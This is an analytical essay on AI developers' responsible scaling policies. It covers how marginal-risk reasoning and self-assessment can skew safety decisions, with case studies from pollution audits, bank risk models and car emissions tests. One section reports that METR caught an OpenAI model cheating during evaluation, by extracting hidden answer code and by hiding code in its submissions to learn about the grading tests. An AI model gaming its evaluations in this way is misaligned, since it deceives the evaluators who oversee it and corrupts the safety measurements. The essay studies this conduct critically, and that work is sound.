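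Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of comparable models already available. Measuring it makes sense for a single decision, but it can go wrong over a series of decisions, even if everybody measures it honestly.

Suppose five developers agree that a yearly chance above 1% of an AI-assisted catastrophe would be intolerable. Each allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 0.3 percentage points to the existing risk.

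| Developer | Risk before release | Risk added | Risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.9% |
| D | 0.9% | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| E | 1.2% | 0.3 | 1.5% |

The total passes 1% when D releases its model, although D has done the same as A and every developer has followed its own rule. If A later releases a better model that adds another 0.3 percentage points, the total is 1.8%. This can happen without any developer understating the risk. If each developer reports 0.3 points when its model really adds 0.5, the total after five releases is 2.5%.

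Bringing the total risk back down is even harder. If the five models are close substitutes, an attacker who loses access to one will use another, so withdrawing any single model might lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Each developer could then truthfully report that its own contribution was about 0.05 points. These contributions would add up to 0.25 points, a sixth of the 1.5% risk that the models pose together, and no developer would be accountable for the rest.

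A fixed baseline would prevent this. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, argues for defining limits as absolute risk above a given baseline. Its example is a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. A 1% limit would have stopped D. But D could fairly complain that A, B and C had used up the allowance, and that the 0.9% would remain whether D stopped or not. The burden of the limit falls entirely on the developer that arrives last, which then has the most to gain from an escape clause. One company's policy can't spread that burden across developers, which is partly why Anthropic now thinks that outside bodies overseeing all the relevant developers would work best.

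### Pause, invoke the clause, or drop the promise

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, consider what Anthropic could have done about a commitment to pause that it might be unable to keep. It could have honoured the commitment and paused when it lacked adequate safeguards, which would have meant falling behind and, in the company's view, losing its ability to do safety research. It could have left the commitment in place and invoked the escape clause when the time came. Or it could drop the commitment openly, explain why and add other measures, as it did in February 2026. Williams and Freund prefer the last option, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain commitments that a company won't follow.

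Their objection to invoking the clause is that it would give Anthropic a perverse incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. This is right, but withdrawing the promise doesn't get rid of the incentive. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by marginal risk when it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high. It then has to publish:

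- what it knows about how competitors' models and protections compare with its own;
- how those comparisons affected its assessment;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited. A company could still avoid both requirements by concluding that the industry-wide risk was only moderate.

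An unwelcome finding now leads to extra disclosure and a board vote, where before it could have led to a halt. These milder consequences should distort the company's conclusions less. This seems a better argument for open withdrawal than the appeal to honesty, since a company can also be honest about invoking an escape clause.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when the evidence about rivals is poor, because the weaker safeguards now stay in force by default. Anthropic still undertakes to delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It also undertakes to do so if it has strong evidence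 that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it can't yet match them. But a company that doesn't look hard at its rivals is unlikely to find such evidence. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The preference for open withdrawal also depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Giving up the promise lost little if the chance was close to zero, but the loss was considerable if the chance was one in five, because the promise also had some effect short of an actual pause. They themselves say that breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk but justifying deployment anyway will not provoke the same reaction.

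Their three options leave out the compromise of keeping the commitment but making the clause harder to abuse, for instance by letting an outsider decide whether a rival had met the condition. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, considered a different compromise, in which Anthropic would draft the new policy but hold it back until it had to invoke the clause. He didn't think this was obviously wrong, but he worried that staff would be working to two incompatible plans. He also worried that invoking the clause would teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments without alarming anyone once these became inconvenient.

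### Whether a lone pause helps

In the example with five close substitutes, one developer's withdrawal reduced a 1.5% risk by 0.05 percentage points. If real models are similarly close substitutes, a pause by one developer has a tiny direct effect, and nearly all of its value, good or bad, depends on how other people react.

Karnofsky denies that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. If it were one, a developer that gave up its pause commitment would look like the first to defect. His reason is that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone doesn't refute the comparison, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also exploit a rival's restraint. He seems to need the stronger claim that these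 companies would reject an offer of joint restraint. That may well be true of some of them, but he doesn't name them, so it is hard to check.

His other argument is about timing. METR's clause, which he helped to develop, assumed that a developer would at some point be able to tell governments that the danger was immediate. He now thinks this overestimated what capability tests can show. He expects a long period in which developers can neither rule a danger out nor prove it to others. He thinks a company that paused at the start of that period would look deluded for raising an alarm it could not substantiate, while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading developer can most credibly propose an end to the race, and a developer that has stopped may not lead for long.

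Williams and Freund see more value in the signal. A pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. The reasoning is that outsiders learn more from a company that gives up revenue by halting sales than from one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. Karnofsky would presumably reply that giving up revenue proves only that the company is sincere. A government could accept that and still think the company was mistaken about the danger. The signal should therefore work best when the company can also show its evidence, and worst in the grey zone, where an if-then framework with precautionary declarations is most likely to call for a pause.

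A critic of the revision objected that companies help to create political will and don't simply have to adapt to it, so Anthropic should be saying loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic cites the political climate as a constraint, though a developer could campaign for a joint slowdown without first stopping on its own. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the point. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short.

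Escape clauses exist so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. But a company that trains models as dangerous as its rivals', on the same schedule and with the same safeguards missing, is no longer careful in the sense that justified the exception. Its defenders have to point to something else it does with its position, such as producing safety research that others adopt or helping to pass laws. Both are possible, and outsiders can check them to some extent. Good intentions wouldn't be enough, because a careless rival could claim them too.

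Karnofsky thinks it could be right for one company to pause alone in some future circumstances, and he would not want Anthropic to press ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked achievable. But he objects to promising a pause in advance, because he has very little confidence that anyone can write down the right conditions. In February 2026 he also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks that August, but the halt was probably too short and too partial to prove him wrong.

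## Evidence from other industries with self-assessed thresholds

The closest evidence on how large these distortions can be comes from older industries in which a measurement by the firm, or by a tester it pays, triggers an expensive duty. Economists have studied several of these industries by comparing that measurement with an independent one.

### Pollution readings just under the limit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. A plant that exceeds its pollution limits risks a fine or closure. The High Court of Gujarat, which set up the scheme in 1996, foresaw the conflict of interest and included safeguards. Audit teams must be recertified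 every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different audit system. To check the existing system, they sent independent engineers to a sample of plants still under it, soon after the auditor's visit, to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

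The engineers' readings did not cluster just under the limit. They would have if the cluster in the other readings had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as they had to or the regulator setting the limit where most plants already were.

The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had made their clients look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to auditors writing down a figure just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably didn't know the true reading. They were more like a developer that tests weakly than one that hides a capability it knows about.

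Around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and the results suggest that these included especially dirty plants.

### The same bank with and without a reason to shade

Every plant in Gujarat faced the same limits, so the trial can't show what auditors would have written if nothing had depended on their reports. A reform of German banking allows that comparison. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could choose to use its own risk models to determine how much capital it needed for each loan. The main input was the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

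Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital requirements, and they reviewed the banks' loan portfolios one at a time over several years. In the meantime, a bank using the new system reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirements depended on them and for loans whose requirements did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the two groups of loans at the 45 German banks that adopted the system, using records from 2008 to 2012.

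| Loans | Average estimated probability of default | Share that defaulted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined the capital | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Estimate did not yet determine the capital | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The banks were too optimistic about the first group and slightly too pessimistic about the second. Since the two groups might contain different sorts of borrower, Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved model for the loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting in the coming year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank with the approved model, where it determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

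The bias was also largest where it reduced required capital the most. The formula that turns estimates into capital requirements is steepest for very safe borrowers, so lowering a low estimate reduces required capital more than lowering a high one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted, roughly nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the default rate was only 1.2 times the reported probability. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

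In the decision model, too, the temptation to skew a judgement grows with how much the assessor stands to lose from an unfavourable one. The German evidence supports that part of the theory well, because the borrower stays the same while the amount the estimate costs the bank varies.

It is less clear how deliberate this was. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same firm, and Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew about the risk. However, they had to reconstruct the interest rates from repayment records, for a small part of the sample. They also found no sign that banks lowered their existing risk estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system. The bias was much stronger in loans made after the reform. One possible reason is that the models use some soft information, such as an opinion of a firm's management, and staff have less reason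 to record a bad opinion once it raises the bank's capital requirement. Another is that a bank tends to win business from firms its model happens to rate too favourably, which requires no bad intent. Behn and colleagues can't rule out this second explanation, and they say they are not alleging fraud.

This case gives reason to doubt two common hopes for AI evaluation, that better measurement will solve the problem and that outside review will. The approved models were, if anything, better than the others at telling firms that would default from firms that wouldn't, yet their estimates were too low overall. A test can rank cases well and still place all of them too far from the threshold. Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models, but they had hundreds to get through, looked at them one at a time, and couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that even models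 written by the supervisors would have avoided the problem, since banks would adapt their behaviour to those as well.

They cite papers by Plosser and Santos, Begley and colleagues, and Berg and Koziol as confirming their findings in other settings. Regulators have also acted on the general problem through the later Basel III reforms, which set a minimum for the estimates and limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

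### When an existing test acquires consequences

European car ratings show how a familiar test changed once large sums depended on it. Carmakers had used the same laboratory test of fuel consumption for about a decade, for consumer labels and limits on other pollutants. In 2007 the EU announced a carbon emissions standard that would rely on the test, and many member states tied car taxes to its results. No carmaker met the standard at the time, and if their fleets had stayed the same, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

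Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the laboratory ratings with fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. The gap between the test and the road was small and fairly stable for cars from before 2007, then grew to an average of more than 50% for 2014 models. They calculate that about 65% of the improvement in laboratory ratings since the policy began was false. The pattern was similar for all carmakers.

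Carmakers could get misleading test results without falsifying them. They funded the independent facilities that ran the tests, and the rules left a lot open. A firm could remove optional equipment to save weight, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. It could also tune an engine to the exact sequence of speeds in the test. The facility would then report accurate results for a car set up in a way that nobody would drive it. An AI developer's truthful report of its test results misleads in the same way if the tests made only a weak attempt to elicit the model's capabilities.

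This evidence shows cause less clearly than the German evidence does, because it mostly compares the years before and after a policy. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may not have driven economically. That could make the gap larger in every year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew. The International Council on Clean Transportation reported similar gaps in several European countries, though its Dutch figures come from the same fuel cards. Tanaka found evidence of gaming in Japan.

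Reynaert and Sallee mainly asked who gained from gaming, and their results cast doubt on relying on customers to keep firms honest. In their simulations, car buyers benefited on balance even when the ratings fooled them, because gaming saved carmakers money and so lowered prices. The harm from the extra carbon emissions fell on everyone. Customers of an AI developer likewise gain when a lenient test brings a useful model to market sooner, while the risk of misuse falls mostly on others.

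### What happened when the auditors' incentives changed

Of these studies, only the Gujarat trial tried out a remedy. Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat at random to a new system, which had four parts:

- the researchers allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit;
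- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors in the new system still put 39% of plants in the narrow band under the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found 14% there.

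Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, which means the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution,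 and it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. It ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Plants that were unlikely to be punished after an accurate reading had little reason to cut pollution, so better measurement changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on the results.

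Because all treated plants got the whole package, the trial can't show the effect of each part. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could pocket higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. There is some separate evidence for the bonus, since reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it started, but that comparison isn't randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

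### How far the comparison reaches AI developers

An AI developer under an if-then framework measures itself, and a slightly better result would spare it burdensome duties. Any outside testers depend on the developer for access to the model, and often for their fee. The same features distorted pollution audits, credit ratings and fuel tests, so they very likely have at least some effect on evaluations of AI models.

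These numbers don't carry over to AI, however, partly because all three studies had solid evidence to check against. Engineers could put a probe in the same chimney, borrowers either defaulted or didn't, and drivers bought a certain number of litres of fuel. There is no comparable check on whether a model would "significantly help" a novice to make a weapon. This makes it harder to prove that a developer has shaded its assessment, and probably leaves more room to do so. Some of the German banks were allowed to estimate additional quantities, such as how much they would lose after a default. On those loans, required capital was lower and actual losses were higher, which suggests that wider discretion made capital requirements match risk less closely, but the difference was not statistically reliable in the stricter comparisons.

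There are also very few AI developers, and each makes only a handful of threshold decisions. Duflo and colleagues had more than 500 pairs of readings from ordinary plants, and Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 records of loans under the new system. Suppose a developer made ten threshold decisions, and honest testing would put the model over the line 30% of the time. Honest testing would still produce a record with one positive finding or none about 15% of the time by chance. Outsiders couldn't detect bias by counting the positive findings in such a record, so they have to look at how the developer reached each decision.

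Reputation might matter more with so few developers. Duflo and colleagues accept that it should work better in concentrated markets, but say recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight. The car industry suggests the same, since it has a fairly small number of well-known brands and the gap grew at all of them.

The difference that most favours AI developers is their staff's motives. The auditors in Gujarat had no particular reason to care about a plant's neighbours, and loan officers don't usually worry about the stability of the banking system. Many people at AI developers took their jobs partly because they worry about dangerous AI, and some of them run the tests. None of the three studies measured the effect of such motives, so the distortion at AI developers could be much smaller, but it could also persist. In Gujarat the same firms gave different answers under different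 rules, and in Germany the bias may have come from many small judgements that nobody thought of as dishonest. A tester who believes that the company's success is good for safety may also find it easy to resolve doubts about a borderline model in the company's favour.

The cases in this section may well be worse than average, because self-assessment that works well attracts less attention from researchers. Before the trial in Gujarat began, for example, the regulator, the auditors and the plants had all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable.

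Finally, the plants, banks and carmakers could not write their own rules. A plant over the particle limit could clean up or pay for a falsely low reading, but it couldn't redefine particles or raise the limit. An AI developer can change its threshold, its tests and the safeguards it requires, usually without anyone's permission. Its measurements might therefore be more accurate than those in Gujarat simply because changing the rules is an easier way to avoid the expense of crossing a threshold.

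## How far a capability finding depends on the tester's choices

The German banks could shade their estimates partly because honest analysts could have disagreed about the same borrower. Honest testers can also disagree about the capabilities of the same AI model, sometimes by a very large factor. The more they can disagree, the more a developer could lean towards the answer it wants without saying anything false. This doesn't show that any developer has done so, and much of what is known about this discretion comes from testers who published their own doubts.

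### How the tester runs the model

The simplest choice is how many tries to allow. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. A tester who allows one try will record a success rate of 10%. With ten tries and some way of recognising a right answer, the rate is 65%, and with thirty it is 96%. The relevant figure depends on how quickly an attacker can check each attempt. Someone writing malicious software can run it and see immediately whether it works, so the high figure is probably closer to the real danger. Someone growing cells may need a week to find out that one attempt has failed.

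Testers also decide what tools to give the model and how much further training to try. Anthropic's 2023 allowance for this, 1% of the cost of the original training, is best treated as historical. By Anthropic's account, models were then essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long series of actions. An evaluation team now has far more set-ups to try, and so more chances to stop before it finds the best one.

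Safety filters can also change a result. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long work tasks in 11 fields, described in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thought filters had lowered both scores. When it left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters had operated, Astra came first.

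Leaving out a field removes its tasks as well as the filters, so the result doesn't show how Astra would have scored with the filters off. The biology results are a clearer warning, because anyone who read those scores as a ranking of dangerous knowledge would probably be misled. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best, which SemiAnalysis attributed to looser filters.

Outside testers may also have little time. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it had ten business days and used five tasks. It was testing whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold. A longer evaluation might have found much the same, but readers can't tell that from the result alone.

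### One model, three scores

After the model has finished its tasks, the tester still has to decide what counts as a success. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is an estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR records how long people take to complete a large set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. A horizon of eleven hours therefore means eleven hours of human work, however long the model takes.

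In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work.

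| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally records a failure when a model breaks the rules, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with weeks of human work when it only found a flaw in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The suite already had few such tasks, since only 31 of its 228 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

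METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The standard method also depends on catching the cheating, since an undetected attempt would count as a success. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could alter the estimate without changing the scoring rule.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models has recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, 24-fold growth takes about a year and a half. The lowest value, 11.3 hours, also makes the model look unexceptional. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

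METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was a sensible use of the evidence it had, and it was open about the problem. But a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and developers set capability thresholds partly to detect such jumps.

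The choice of tasks affects a finding as much as the marking does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer testing whether its model could automate research might therefore get a worrying result from coding tasks but a reassuring one from tasks that need judgement. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

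### From test scores to a laboratory

For biological weapons, a model's answers to written questions are only indirect evidence of what a person could do with its help. Earlier studies that tested people often went no further than written plans. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, describes one such study by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

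In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through five tasks using harmless materials. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants any biology or told them which materials to use.

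The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. Other comparisons were more favourable to AI. With AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

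Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but ran it because so few people had finished the individual tasks.

A tester could accurately quote the main outcome to reassure people or the 21 steps to alarm them. Hong and colleagues limited their own choices by registering the main outcome beforehand and by not telling the people who judged the samples who had used AI. They still had to make some decisions late, such as lowering the standard for successful virus production fivefold after the study because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They made this change before they knew which results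 came from which group.

### Why both readings survive

The trial was too small for such a hard task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By a rough calculation, such a result should change people's minds only slightly. Suppose doubling the odds counts as serious help. A trial of this size would then give a null result 64% of the time if AI gives serious help, and about 95% of the time if it makes no difference. After a null result, someone who was 80% sure of serious help should be about 73% sure, and someone who was 20% sure should be about 14% sure. In the earlier example, where the developer promised to declare at 0.3, the first person would still want a declaration and the second still wouldn't.

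People who think the risk is low can point out that almost everyone in the study failed, even though the researchers had simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and its contents. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who think the risk is high can reply that the models date from mid-2025 and that the participants weren't skilled at using them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better software built around the models.

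A capability finding may also depend on how skilled the user is at eliciting help from the model. A benchmark written by experts may overstate how much a model helps novices, who don't know what to ask and can't spot a wrong answer. A trial with untrained novices may understate how much the model would help a more determined novice. Practice with the models might not be enough to close the gap, since participants who used AI more heavily were not reliably better at growing cells.

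Anthropic says it supported this trial and found the results ambiguous. Karnofsky's account of the 2026 revision also mentions a well-resourced randomised trial that failed to settle the question. This is probably the same trial, though he doesn't name it and described its results as forthcoming six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper.

The trial is a good example of the grey zone, which Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that they are safe, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that they are dangerous either. In May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Longer studies can reduce the uncertainty, but stronger models are available by the time they finish. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two new models came out before the eight weeks were over.

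A larger trial would help but would take longer to organise. A developer might therefore spend years in uncertainty, with a fairly precise answer about its old models and only a rough one about its newest. Its decisions in that time depend heavily on where it puts the burden of proof and what it believed before it saw the evidence.

### When staff judgement replaces the tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer measure how capable they are. A saturated test can't rule out a capability, so a developer without harder tests has to rely on other evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. In its first Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the total risk from its models, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's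 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If a company had promised to act at 30%, even a unanimous "unlikely" would not show whether that threshold had been reached. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

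METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Employees read in the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. A label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. According to Anthropic, they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

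METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had read only summaries of them. But following up with only one side can skew a result even without pressure. Suppose one person in five, on either side, had misread the question and would switch if asked again. Asking only the five worried employees again would leave four worried. Asking all 16 again would also move about two of the other eleven into the worried group, for a total of about six. Anthropic had an understandable reason to check the surprising answers, and people tend to check such answers more than expected ones.

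METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report.

Staff estimates sometimes err against the company's interests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with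 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

That estimate also depended on what METR counted. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times, and adding models it had not yet released raised the figure to 1.9. Whether such a speed-up is large enough to matter under the policy is a further judgement. One METR researcher, quoted by the commentator Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check that reading because, as Infobae reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

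## What an insider reports from Anthropic

Outsiders can study a company's test results and staff surveys, but they can't see how much the staff wanted a particular answer. Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest inside account of this in a long personal defence of Anthropic's revised policy, which he published the day the company released the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky had helped METR with the original idea of RSPs, and he started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first one. He joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility, and later led its revision. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one critic expects a stock-market listing to make him a billionaire through her.

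Karnofsky judges a safety policy by how much risk it removes for each unit of "business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks burdensome requirements with small benefits backfire. They take up the time of the people who care most about safety, who usually end up doing the work. Everyone else is tempted to follow only the letter of a rule that seems unreasonable, and a whole company can turn against safety policies. Someone who distrusts AI companies might accept all of this in order to constrain them as tightly as possible, and Karnofsky calls that view fair as far as it goes. He objects that AI changes quickly, so a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong thing.

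### A shared goal for blocking jailbreaks

Karnofsky counts the protection against jailbreaks that ASL-3 requires for weapons-related uses as a partial success. He believes it is stronger than it would have been without something very like the RSP. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

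Building the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update the setup whenever the filters or the systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Anthropic also had to make sure that partner companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. The people involved had different managers and other priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

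Karnofsky thinks that without the policy some of them would have made this a priority and others wouldn't, and protection would have stayed weak because so many things have to go right. In a made-up example where six teams each have an 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that all six do it is about 26%. If a shared goal raises each team's chance to 95%, the overall chance rises to about 74%.

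The RSP made strong protection a public goal that the leadership supported. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might affect this goal and met regularly with the departments involved. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When somebody later proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update, which discouraged risky changes without forbidding them.

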